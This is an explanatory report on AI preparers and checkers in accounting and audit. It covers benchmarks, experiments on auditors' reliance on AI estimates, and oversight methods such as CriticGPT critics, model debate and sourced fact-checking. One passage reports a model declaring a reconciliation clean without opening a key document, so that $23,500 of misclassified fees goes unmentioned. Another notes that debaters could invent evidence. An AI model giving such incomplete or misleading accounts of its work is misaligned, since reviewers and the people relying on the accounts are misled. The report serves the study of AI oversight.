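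At 97.8% accuracy, 22 of every 1,000 entries are wrong, close to the 20 in the invented ledger, while at 87% accuracy 130 are wrong. Digits designed and ran the test and sells the winning system, so someone outside the company should check its figure before anyone plans a review around it.

Much of the disagreement between all these tests comes from what each one counts as a success.

| Test | What it counts | Result |
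|---|---|---|
| AccountingBench | Closeness of balances to an accountant's | Within 1% after one month, later more than 15% off |
| Benchek and colleagues | Marking criteria met | 56.4% for the best model |
| Benchek and colleagues | Tasks entirely right eight times out of eight | 2.6% for the best model |
| *Finch* | Complete workflows | 38.4% for GPT 5.1 Pro |
| DualEntry | Short accounting tasks | About five in six for the best model |
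| Digits | Transactions in the right account | 87% for the best general model, 97.8% for Digits' own |

A balance can be nearly right while many of the entries behind it are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Some errors don't affect the bank balance. In AccountingBench, Claude entered a hosting cost as a software subscription instead of a direct cost of the service the company sold. This mistake changes the company's gross profit, which investors in software companies watch closely, but leaves its cash and final profit unchanged.

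### A five-stage test of the checker

In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the most complete test of an AI checker on a financial statement audit. They collected 371 financial statements from S&P 500 companies. Real transaction records are confidential, so GPT-4 invented transactions that add up to the published figures. It also planted errors in copies of the statements by removing a row, changing a number, adding a row or putting an item in the wrong category. People verified the material.

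The benchmark, which the researchers also published as *AuditBench*, tests a model in five stages. The model first judges whether the statement is right, then identifies the error, explains how to resolve it, cites the relevant accounting standard and corrects the statement. These are GPT-4's results on random samples of 150 statements.

| Stage | Measure | One error | Several errors |
|---|---|---|---|
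| Judgement | Correct verdict | 100% | 100% |
| Identification | Correct type of error | 89.9% | 75.2% |
| Identification | Correct entry in the table | 73.7% | 58.7% |
| Resolution | Similarity in meaning to the reference answer, out of 1 | 0.878 | 0.792 |
| Citation | Right standard ranked first | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| Citation | Right standard among the first five | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| Correction | Overlap with the correct statement, out of 1 | 0.783 | 0.742 |
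| Whole audit | Success at every stage | 4.1% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 flagged every statement that contained errors and none that didn't. But it often failed to identify the wrong entry, and it usually ranked the wrong standard first. (The paper's discussion puts GPT-4's accuracy on error types at about 50%, which doesn't match the table.) A reviewer with this output knows there is a problem but still has to find it, decide what the rules require and correct the accounts.

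The perfect detection scores probably reflect an easy test, since GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, also scored 100%. The errors were planted only in the statements, so a checker could find them by comparing the statements with the correct transactions underneath. An AI preparer is likely to go wrong earlier, when it turns a contract into an entry. The wrong entry then carries through to the statement, so comparing the statement with the transactions would not reveal the error. It may also have helped GPT-4 that it had written the transactions and planted the errors itself.

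Checkers have done far worse on real filings. Thrift (2026), in *FinAuditing*, summarises a benchmark of 1,102 test items from 218 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Language models scored under 14% on it. The items concern a filing's machine-readable structure, such as whether its tagged figures and the links between them are consistent. A low score is weak evidence of whether a model could find a misread contract, but it suggests that a checker that scores 100% on a tidy table won't do as well on a full set of accounts.

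According to gentic.news' *Financial AI Audit Test Reveals LLMs Struggle with Complex Rule-Based Reasoning*, FinRule-Bench, another new test, argues that existing benchmarks don't establish whether models can verify that a correct statement follows the rules. Most entries a checker reads will be correct, so even a low rate of false alarms on them would take up much of a reviewer's day.

### Checking a report against the rules

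Auditors also work through a long list of requirements to check that a company's report discloses everything the accounting rules require. In *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2023) gave six models a requirement and the passages most relevant to it, and asked whether the passages complied. Auditors at PwC Germany supplied the correct answers. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now several generations old.

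PwC cared most about catching non-compliance. On reports under international accounting standards, the largest Llama 2 model did best, finding 96% of the cases in which the passages did not comply. When it answered "no", it was right 80% of the time. But "no" was the correct answer for 82 of the 100 requirements in the sample, so a program that always answered "no" would have caught every case and been right 82% of the time.

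The wording of the prompt greatly affected the results. With another of the eight prompts, the same Llama model found only 17.5% of the non-compliant cases. An audit firm that tested one prompt and then let staff rewrite it would no longer know how well its checker worked.

On the German-law reports, the auditors had labelled 23 of 120 cases "unclear". No model identified those cases, and Berger and colleagues suggest that the models may have been overconfident in answering yes or no. That would defeat the safeguard in the FRC's contract example, which relies on the model to pass uncertain questions to a person. Berger and colleagues were not confident in off-the-shelf models for this work.

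Models can also differ in their overall assessments of a client. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) ran a trial in which several models assessed the same fictional client differently. A firm that uses only one model would not see such differences.

### Why a clean reconciliation can hide a wrong classification

One task that Benchek and colleagues published shows how a checker can correctly compare two records and still miss the misstatement. A law firm pays some costs for its clients and expects to recover them. Those costs belong in an asset account for client advances, while its other costs are ordinary expenses. The task was to reconcile the firm's record of advances with its general ledger and look for costs in the wrong account.

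Muse Spark 1.1 compared two records and found that they agreed, at $0.00. Three other comparisons also passed. The model reported that the ledger needed no adjustment, pending a check of some records kept elsewhere. But $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees had been recorded as expenses when they belonged in client advances. Both records showed zero because neither included the fees. The model had retrieved the bills but had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the money.

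The model did find $2,950 of mislabeled costs, and a reviewer might well take that small catch as a sign of a careful check. The marking scheme wouldn't correct this impression, since it gives all 24 criteria equal weight and the model still met 11 of them. A reviewer can't tell from any of these percentages whether the errors are material.

A bank reconciliation has the same weakness as the customer's confirmation in the machine sale, because the bank statement and the ledger can agree on the amount paid even if the company has counted too much of it as revenue.

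Automated checks are good at removing errors that leave two records unequal, like a dropped row or a sum that doesn't add up. The errors that still reach the human reviewer will therefore tend to be ones that balance, such as a cost in the wrong category, revenue in the wrong period, a transaction missing from both records, or an invented one that fills a gap. To find these, the reviewer needs the underlying document and knowledge of the rules, and a clean reconciliation makes anyone less likely to look.

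Reviewers could get more help from the agent's activity log than from its conclusions. A list of relevant files that the agent never opened would have pointed to the law firm's missing document. A list of entries that an agent posted after a reconciliation failed would be the natural place to look for plugs. Reviewers could make both lists without another model's opinion about the accounts.

### No test yet runs the preparer and checker together

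None of these tests measures how many errors an AI checker misses in books kept by an AI preparer. The preparer tests have no second system reviewing the work, and the checkers in *AuditBench* looked for errors that GPT-4 had planted. In the invented ledger, the number of mistakes that stayed hidden depended on the share of errors that both systems would make. That share therefore remains unknown for real accounting work.

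Some evidence suggests that different models can make the same mistake. On one task, Benchek and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a new lease as the company's total. On another, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted an incorrect cost variance after taking the cost from the same source. The researchers give these as examples and don't report how often models shared an error. The examples also don't show that either model would have accepted the other's answer on review, since a model may spot a mistake in another's work that it would have made itself.

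Researchers could run a proper test with existing data. Nine models attempted 160 tasks eight times each, producing 11,520 answers that researchers could mark against criteria written by accountants. They could give each answer to a second model, then count how many failed criteria it flagged and how many criteria it challenged that the answer had met. An accountant with a fixed number of hours could then review the answers with and without those flags.

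## Experiments on auditors who receive evidence or drafts from AI

Long before AI, researchers tested how well auditors review other people's work by giving them workpapers with seeded errors and counting how many they found. In most of the newer experiments with AI, auditors receive an estimate from an AI system, and researchers measure how closely they follow it. An auditor can follow an AI system closely without being good at noticing when it is wrong, so the newer results are weaker evidence of how well auditors find errors than the older ones.

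### Errors in colleagues' workpapers

The older studies divide errors into mechanical and conceptual errors. A mechanical error is a slip in doing or recording the work, such as a missing signature or an adjustment with its debit and credit reversed. A conceptual error is a failure of judgement, such as putting a bond in the wrong category or approving its year-end value after checking only its purchase price.

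Junior and senior auditors tend to find different errors. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found that seniors identified conceptual errors more accurately than junior staff, while juniors were better at mechanical ones. A junior and a senior together outperformed two juniors or two seniors. Ramsay (1994) had found a similar difference between seniors and managers. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, combined the results of auditors who had worked alone, and again seniors found more of the mechanical errors and managers more of the conceptual ones.

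*Research Summary 13* (Bamber and Ramsay, 2001) describes a test with 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm, in which some reviewers looked only for the errors their rank is good at finding and others looked for everything. The specialised reviewers took longer on average and made more mistakes. Audit firms could now divide the work in a similar way, by leaving mechanical errors to an AI checker and having people concentrate on conceptual ones. That might work better than dividing the job between two people, but Bamber and Ramsay's result is a good reason to test it first.

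Inexperienced reviewers can find very few errors. In the doctoral dissertation *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, Carrasco (2016) gave accounting students workpapers with eight seeded errors, covering a fictional canoe company's investments. The 67 students in the final analysis had about seven weeks of audit experience on average and found about one error each.

Carrasco also tested whether preparing workpapers or having a manager in the room helped students find errors. Some students first prepared similar workpapers for another client, while others reviewed finished ones. Some worked alone, and others shared the room with a woman playing an audit manager, who was busy with something else and would not be reviewing their work. Students who had prepared workpapers and had the manager in the room found 1.57 errors on average, while the other three groups found between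 0.68 and 1.06. Nearly all of the best group's advantage was in mechanical errors.

The participants were students, so we can't assume the one-in-eight rate holds at audit firms. The experiment is more interesting as a test of whether juniors learn to review workpapers by preparing them. If they do, having AI prepare all the workpapers would be a problem. The results give this idea only modest support. Students who prepared workpapers without the manager present did no better than those who had only reviewed, and preparing made no clear difference to conceptual errors. But the students had only one practice session, and several years of preparing workpapers could well have a larger effect.

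*Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that reviewers are also overconfident in their judgements about workpaper errors, with no difference between junior staff and seniors. An audit firm therefore can't learn much about the quality of a review by asking the reviewer how sure they are, whether a person or an AI drafted the workpaper.

### Whether the preparer's wording sways the reviewer

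A reviewer who reads a memo sees the evidence as the preparer chose to present it. *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions* (Tan and Yip-Ow, 2001) reports an experiment in which auditors reviewed a memo about whether a client's major customer would pay its debt. Some memos were neutral, while others emphasized the evidence for the preparer's conclusion and played down the rest. The reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted, evidently because they noticed the slant and allowed for it.

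This is reassuring about slanted memos, but it also means reviewers gave more weight to a conclusion when the prose was neutral. A language model can write an even-toned memo that supports a wrong conclusion, and a reviewer who watches for signs of advocacy would find none. Tan and Yip-Ow did not test reviewers on such memos.

Auditors also vary in how well they allow for slant in the workpapers they review. Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, found that this depended on the reviewer's rank and sensitivity to stylization, and that a reviewer's habits could help or hinder. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) reports strong evidence that auditors tailor their workpapers to the person who will review them. The auditors were less aware that their subordinates did the same.

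The form of the memo can also affect auditors' judgements. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, found this by comparing memos that supported a conclusion, balanced memos and memos organised by component, in a case based on a real client that had experienced fraud. When an AI system drafts the memo, whoever writes its prompt chooses the form, and that choice probably applies to every client.

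### Auditors who discount the AI system's estimate

The best-known experiment on auditors and AI found that auditors relied too little on AI. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) report that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a company's estimate when the contradictory evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The difference was larger when the company had based the estimate on relatively objective inputs.

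An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the design in detail. The participants, 170 audit seniors from the four largest firms with about four years' experience on average, took charge of the audit of a fictional bank. A bank sets money aside for loans that borrowers may not repay, and the amount depends partly on the value of the property securing each loan. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had set aside too little and overstated its earnings by $28 million. The firm had updated old property valuations with three price indices, while the bank had used only the two that gave the highest values.

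Half the auditors read that this evidence came from their firm's valuation specialists, and half that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. Both groups saw the same figures and the same assurances about accuracy. The experiment also varied the bank's own method. In the less structured version, loan officers and analysts valued the property using their judgement and a variety of techniques. Managers in the more structured version applied detailed market data to every loan in the same way. Each auditor then proposed a correction to the bank's figure.

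Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, used a similar design with 98 audit managers. The estimate was what an insurance company would have to pay in claims, and the amount in dispute was again $28 million. The researchers varied how fully the specialist or AI system explained its assumptions.

| Case | Condition | Average correction, evidence from human specialists | Average correction, evidence from AI |
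|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | Less structured method at the bank | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Bank loans | More structured method at the bank | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Insurance claims | Brief explanation of the evidence | $19.2 million | $12.8 million |
| Insurance claims | More specific explanation | $15.7 million | $16.7 million |

In the bank case, when the bank used a structured method, auditors corrected about 71% of the disputed amount if human specialists contradicted it and 40% if the AI system did. When the bank's method was less structured, it made no significant difference whether the contradiction came from specialists or AI. Auditors thought more highly of the structured evidence in both cases, but this led to clearly smaller corrections only when the contradiction came from AI.

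A structured method can still be biased, and the draft points out that changing one price index would alter the value of every loan. A company's AI preparer can apply one method uniformly to thousands of items and document each step, so its estimates might look like the bank's more structured ones. If so, auditors would be most likely to discount their AI checker when an AI preparer had made the company's figure look rigorous. This is a guess about how the result would carry over, because no one in this experiment knew of any AI at the bank.

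This well-known result also depends on excluding 29 of the 199 auditors, who had answered questions about the case wrongly. With everyone included, the combined effect of source and structure was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so the experiment mostly measured reactions to an unfamiliar technology. Auditors who use AI every week may react differently.

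### What a fuller explanation changed

Commerford and Holman expected auditors to rely on simple cues, such as whether the source was human, when a memo gave them little to think about. The brief memo outlined the method and assumptions. The specific memo also covered the factors behind the key assumption, how much people would drive after the pandemic. More driving means more accidents and more claims. The insurance company expected travel to stay 16% below its historical level, while the specialist or AI system predicted 10% below.

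With the brief memo, auditors proposed corrections about $6.4 million smaller when the evidence came from AI than when it came from human specialists. With the specific memo, this gap disappeared because auditors relied more on the AI system and less on the human specialists. Neither change was statistically significant by the usual standard, although the overall pattern was.

Explanations may reduce aversion to AI, but the fall in reliance on human specialists suggests that detail may also give people something to disagree with, which a reviewer needs. Because both memos presented the same view and neither contained a planted flaw, the experiment can't show whether auditors examined the reasoning or were impressed by its length.

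### Calling the system "learning" or "static"

Auditors also respond to how their firm describes the system. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023), 100 experienced auditors considered an oil and gas company's patent for drilling technology. The company had already recorded a loss of $13.2 million on the patent, and the audit firm's system suggested that the loss should be $10.5 million larger. Some auditors read that the system used learning algorithms, which adapt over time, while others read that its algorithms were static. The researchers also varied how uncertain future gas prices looked.

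When prices looked uncertain, auditors proposed an average correction of $6.6 million with the "learning" system and $5.0 million with the "static" one. That difference was marginal (p = 0.06), even on a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction. When prices looked steadier, the "static" system did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

A second experiment used 145 people recruited online, all with degrees in business or economics. They first valued the patent themselves, then saw the system's value and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far they moved:

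weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − system's estimate)

A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and a weight of one means adopting it. Someone who starts at $10 million, is advised $8 million and settles on $9 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants again gave more weight to the "learning" system when uncertainty was high.

The system's estimate was always 20% below the participant's first estimate, so anyone who entered $10 million saw $8 million. This was a sensible way to measure influence, because everyone faced the same proportional disagreement. But the system's number therefore contained no independent information about the patent, and people still moved towards it more readily when the description was attractive.

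Preferring an adaptive system in a changing market can be reasonable. In Gies Business' *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025), which covers the published version of this work, Ulla advises firms that how they describe a system's capabilities can significantly affect how much people rely on it. The advice is sound, but a firm that wants its staff to use a new tool could misuse it by changing the description, which is much faster than improving the tool.

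### When AI makes auditors feel out of date

*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) traces aversion to the auditor's sense of professional worth. In two experiments, highly experienced auditors ranked their own skills, mostly putting analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about the importance of their strongest skills and others about their weakest.

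Next, in a seemingly unrelated task, they assessed the discount rate a company had proposed for converting future income into a present value. A low rate makes an asset look more valuable. A human valuation specialist advised them that the company's rate was aggressive. The experiment varied only the amount of AI used to produce this advice, keeping the specialist's qualifications and conclusion the same.

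Auditors who had written about their weakest skills were more likely to discount advice that relied heavily on AI, and they thought the specialist was less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount it. In the second experiment, those who had written about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than a neutral comparison group that had written about their commute.

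Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, adds that the researchers recruited from several major audit firms in the Netherlands and ran the sessions in person, on paper. That should have kept participants' attention on the task. Moone quotes one researcher calling the effects "really strong", but neither account quantifies them.

This experiment is closer to ordinary audit work than the ones with a named AI system, because the advice came from a colleague who had used AI, much as an audit manager might read a junior's AI-assisted workpaper. The auditors who discounted the advice also became less sceptical of the company, since ignoring the specialist meant accepting more of an aggressive estimate. Their distrust of AI therefore worked against professional scepticism, although the two can look alike.

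The researchers suggest that firms reinforce traditional skills alongside AI training, and say "skill building" instead of "upskilling". This seems harmless and may help, but the researchers measured willingness to accept good advice. An auditor who has just written a paragraph about their own analytical talents might be better at challenging bad AI-based advice, or might be more relaxed about accepting it.

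### Executives on the other side of the audit

When an audit firm's AI system disagrees with a company's figure, the company's managers decide whether to change the figure. They know the business better than the auditor does, so they are also a check on the auditor's AI.

Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie with 115 financial executives, 62% of them chief executives, finance chiefs or controllers. The executives had to decide the value of a fictional company's patent after seeing the auditor's estimate. The researchers told some that the company used AI in its financial reporting and others that it used human specialists. They also varied whether the auditor's estimate came from a person or an AI system.

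The executives accepted AI evidence more readily only when their own company also used AI. Those executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when it came from AI than when it came from a person, a difference of $1,045,391 on the patent. Executives whose company relied on people rated the two sources about equally reasonable. Neither group showed the aversion to AI that Commerford and colleagues found in auditors.

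The school presents this as good news for audit firms that adopt AI, but it's less obviously good for the accounts. The executives were more willing to accept the audit system's figure when both the company and the audit firm used AI, which is also when the danger of shared errors is greatest. The experiment did not test whether the executives would have spotted a bad valuation.

### Evidence of too much reliance

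Auditors also relied on weak evidence before AI. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* cites the Parmalat and ZZZ Best frauds, in which auditors apparently accepted forged documents by fax or photocopy instead of insisting on originals. The paper is about analytical procedures, which compare a recorded figure with the figure the auditor expects. A match means little if the expectation is rough, but it is appealing because it lets everyone move on, as does a clean report from an AI checker.

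Few experiments have directly tested auditors' over-reliance on generative AI. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two. They start from self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated by control over their work, a sense of competence and connection with others. They suspect that automation weakens all three, because the auditor makes fewer decisions, learns less by doing and deals more with software than with colleagues.

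In the first experiment, junior auditors would either complete a task on a bank's loan losses themselves or prompt a generative AI tool to do it. They would then answer questions about their motivation and take a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the second, more senior auditors would do the loan task in one of these two ways and then make a judgement on another audit task. Before that, some would rank what motivates them in their work, to test whether this offset any harm from using AI.

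The proposal contains predictions and no results, so it isn't yet evidence that automation makes auditors less careful. But it raises a possibility that the other experiments don't cover: an auditor who accepts good AI output in the morning might then do worse that afternoon on a judgement that doesn't involve AI. A firm that assessed its tool only by the quality of the automated work would not notice the connection.

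CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* summarises an experiment in which auditors looked for fraud risks with or without generative AI. Novices with AI identified more relevant risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with AI did best. Brainstorming suits these tools because an unhelpful suggestion usually wastes only a few minutes, whereas a mistaken AI-drafted conclusion that everything is in order can leave a misstatement in the accounts. Success at listing risks is therefore weak evidence that auditors would catch mistakes in an AI-written workpaper.

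### Whether explanations and accuracy figures help find errors

Watson's doctoral dissertation, *Through the Looking Glass* (2024), tested whether people rely more on an AI tool when they see figures for its past reliability or an explanation of its process. Participants relied more on the tool when they saw the reliability figures. Explaining the process did not significantly increase reliance, although Watson thinks the experiment was probably too small to detect an effect.

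Watson aimed to overcome aversion, so more reliance counted as success. That is reasonable when the tool is right. But a past accuracy rate applies equally to every output, so a reviewer can't use it to identify which ones are wrong. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 workpapers, 90 with the right conclusion and ten with a wrong one.

| Reviewer | Correct drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|
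| Wary of AI, accepts 60% of everything | 54 of 90 | 6 of 10 |
| Has seen a good accuracy figure, accepts 90% of everything | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| Compares the drafts with the source documents | 85 of 90 | 2 of 10 |

The accuracy figure helps the second reviewer, who makes the right decision on 82 drafts, compared with 58 for the wary reviewer, and spends far less time redoing sound work. But the second reviewer also accepts three more wrong conclusions than the wary one. The third reviewer accepts almost as many drafts in total as the second and rejects eight of the ten wrong ones. An experiment that used only correct drafts would record acceptance rates of 60%, 90% and 94%, and the second and third reviewers would look much the same.

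Most of the experiments on auditors can show whether they reject good evidence, but not whether they catch a mistake in it. In the bank case, the AI system's evidence used all three price indices while the managers had picked the two that suited them, so a larger correction was the better answer. Peecher and colleagues likewise had their specialist give sound advice and the company use an aggressive rate. The insurance and patent cases were more open, since no one could know how much people would drive or what gas would cost, but the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's work there either.

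Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment, even in 2025 or 2026, that measures how many planted errors auditors find in AI-written workpapers, or whether citations help auditors catch a false conclusion. Researchers have tested how people in other fields respond to wrong AI answers, sometimes with a second AI to help, but those people were not working under audit rules or signing off on the result.

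Researchers could easily adapt the older method by putting Carrasco's eight errors into an AI-written workpaper and telling half the auditors that a colleague wrote it. They could add an omission as a ninth error, such as a side agreement that is in the contract file but not in the draft. Comparing drafts with and without citations would show whether citations helped auditors find the errors or only made the draft more convincing.

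### How aversion and over-reliance can both be real

These findings are compatible if auditors' attitudes to AI vary, as their attitudes to human specialists did. Commerford and Holman cite earlier research in which auditors sometimes accepted a specialist's conclusions at face value and sometimes treated contrary evidence in the specialist's work as irrelevant.

One difference is the task. In the experiments that found aversion, auditors judged estimates with no certain answer, and the AI system contradicted the company. Over-reliance is more of a danger in routine work, when the system reports that the records agree and no one has raised a problem. An auditor who disputes a patent valuation may still accept a reconciliation without checking it.

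An auditor's rank probably also affects how they respond to AI. Aversion to AI appeared among seniors, managers and highly experienced auditors, who had views of their own and, in the Dutch study, a professional identity to protect. A junior has less basis for questioning a fluent draft. However, the experiments with auditors haven't compared how different ranks respond to the same faulty AI output, and they don't show what auditors do in actual firms.

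The point at which reviewers see the AI's work may also matter. In the bank and insurance cases, auditors weighed the AI's figure against one from management. When AI writes the first draft, the reviewer may have no competing figure unless they work one out. The online participants who valued the patent before seeing the system's estimate had their own figure to defend.

Auditors may also show both tendencies partly because they prefer the answer that causes the least trouble. In the experiments on aversion, auditors who discounted the AI left more of the company's estimate unchanged, and accepting an AI-written workpaper that reports no problems also leaves the company's figure unchanged. No experiment has tested this explanation, but it would fit an auditor who shows both tendencies on the same day.

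Suppose a senior on the equipment maker's audit approves forty AI-drafted workpapers on maintenance contracts without opening a contract, because every reconciliation agrees. Later that day, the audit firm's AI system values one of the company's patents well below the finance director's figure, and the senior proposes correcting only 40% of the difference. The senior trusts AI too much on the workpapers and possibly too little on the patent, and the company's number barely changes in either case.

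## Experiments on people who judge AI work with help from another AI

The senior who approved forty workpapers without opening a contract could have asked a second AI system to check them for faults first. AI researchers have tested this kind of help because the companies that build language models need people to judge answers that are getting harder to judge. Their experiments include plenty of wrong AI answers, so the researchers can measure how many mistakes people catch, which isn't possible in most experiments with auditors. The participants were mostly contractors and online workers who judged computer code, stories and factual claims, and none of them reviewed accounts.

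### A critic that lists faults

At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. They called it CriticGPT. A review with its help goes like this:

1. ChatGPT writes a program in response to a request.
2. CriticGPT reads the request and the program, quotes the lines with apparent faults and comments on each.
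3. A person receives the program and a review form that already contains these comments. They can keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own.
4. The person submits the finished review.

To find out how many bugs reviewers missed, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors, had about five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on a program. They could run the code and consult manuals.

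CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did on their own. On another set of programs, with bugs that ChatGPT had introduced, contractors wrote much more complete reviews with CriticGPT's comments than without. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems, and the contractors did not delete all of these comments. Their assisted reviews contained more such comments than their unassisted reviews, though fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews.

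The assisted reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Contractors often kept or deleted its comments but less often added new ones. This could be a problem for any firm that plans to leave mechanical errors to an AI checker and have people look for conceptual ones. People who start from a list of faults may simply edit it, so the firm might have to ask them separately to look for conceptual errors.

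OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the criticism and reviewed the answer, and in 24% of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers who saw no criticism rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, rechecking approved workpapers looks like a good use for an AI checker, provided reviewers expect most of its objections to be minor or wrong.

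False alarms would probably take more work to rule out in accounting than in programming. A programmer can check an alleged bug by running the program, but an auditor who doubts an alleged misstatement has to read the contract and apply the revenue rules.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a more recent test of AI critics in scientific peer review. The study, by Kim and colleagues (a different group from the one that measured correlated errors), involved 45 scientists and 82 papers from Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review. But the model's criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did. AI critics have improved since 2024, but people still have to identify and reject their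 false criticisms.

Several people who read the same AI critique may also stop judging independently. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read one AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish an effect. But in an audit, the manager, the partner and the quality reviewer might all start from the same AI checker's report, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

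*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence used one AI system to write reviews of papers and a second model to look for problems in the reviews. People read every review that the second model flagged. The second model did not have the papers, so it could flag a review that looked careless but could not check whether the review was right about the paper. An AI checker that reads a workpaper without the underlying contract has the same limitation. The team also checked a random sample of 100 reviews for invented citations, and this check did not depend on the second model's flags.

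### Two models that argue opposite sides

Debate gives the human judge an opponent for every argument. In the version that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested, the steps were:

1. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story that the judge cannot see.
2. The researchers assign each copy a different answer to a question about the story. One answer is right and the other is wrong.
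3. The copies argue for three rounds and can quote the story. Software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text.
4. The judge reads the transcript, which is at most 900 words long, then picks an answer and gives a level of confidence.

For comparison, some judges had only one AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers recruited 30 judges, kept 21 after training and collected 953 judgements in the final test. Judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two possible answers, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. The single adviser misled judges most when it argued for the wrong answer.

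Judges also had a fairly good idea of when a debate had settled the question. When the researchers kept only judgements made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. An audit firm could similarly have reviewers go back to the documents whenever a debate left them unsure.

The researchers then used AI judges to test the effect of varying how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. A skilled debater can expose an opponent's mistakes, and a single adviser has no opponent to do this.

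The verified quotations matter a great deal because, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could otherwise invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. When human judges chose the wrong answer in a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often with badly chosen quotations.

For the equipment maker, one copy of the AI could argue that the December revenue is £97,000 and the other that it is £120,000, both quoting the contract. That could work well for a difficult clause in a long document. It would save little time on ordinary contracts, because a 900-word debate takes nearly four minutes to read and a careful reading of the contract takes five. Someone also has to suspect that two treatments are possible before the copies can debate them. And if the company has left a side agreement out of the file, neither copy can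 quote it.

The human judges in this experiment were more accurate than the AI judges, the best of which reached 76%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. Both results support having a person judge the debate instead of a cheaper model.

### A verdict with its sources

Google DeepMind's research on fact-checking is closer to audit, because reviewers can open the AI system's sources. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Their fact-checking model works in five steps:

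1. It splits a sentence into separate claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selects quotations from what it finds.
4. It explains whether the quotations support the claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. The model was right on 87.7% of sentences, while 475 people working without it averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. A firm would pass these cases to a reviewer, much as the FRC's contract tool does with its uncertain questions.

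Groups averaging 72 people then saw different parts of the model's output on the uncertain sentences. Only the group that saw search results and quotations, without the model's reasoning or verdict, was significantly more accurate overall than unaided people. The quotations helped when the model's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did best when the model was right, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

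One group saw a debate in which one output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate. The debate neither helped nor misled people, and the researchers think they may have ignored it. It had only one round, and people could also search the web themselves, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges depended on the debaters for everything they knew about the story. An auditor with the contract open can also check the evidence directly, so debate may help auditors less than Khan and colleagues' 88% suggests.

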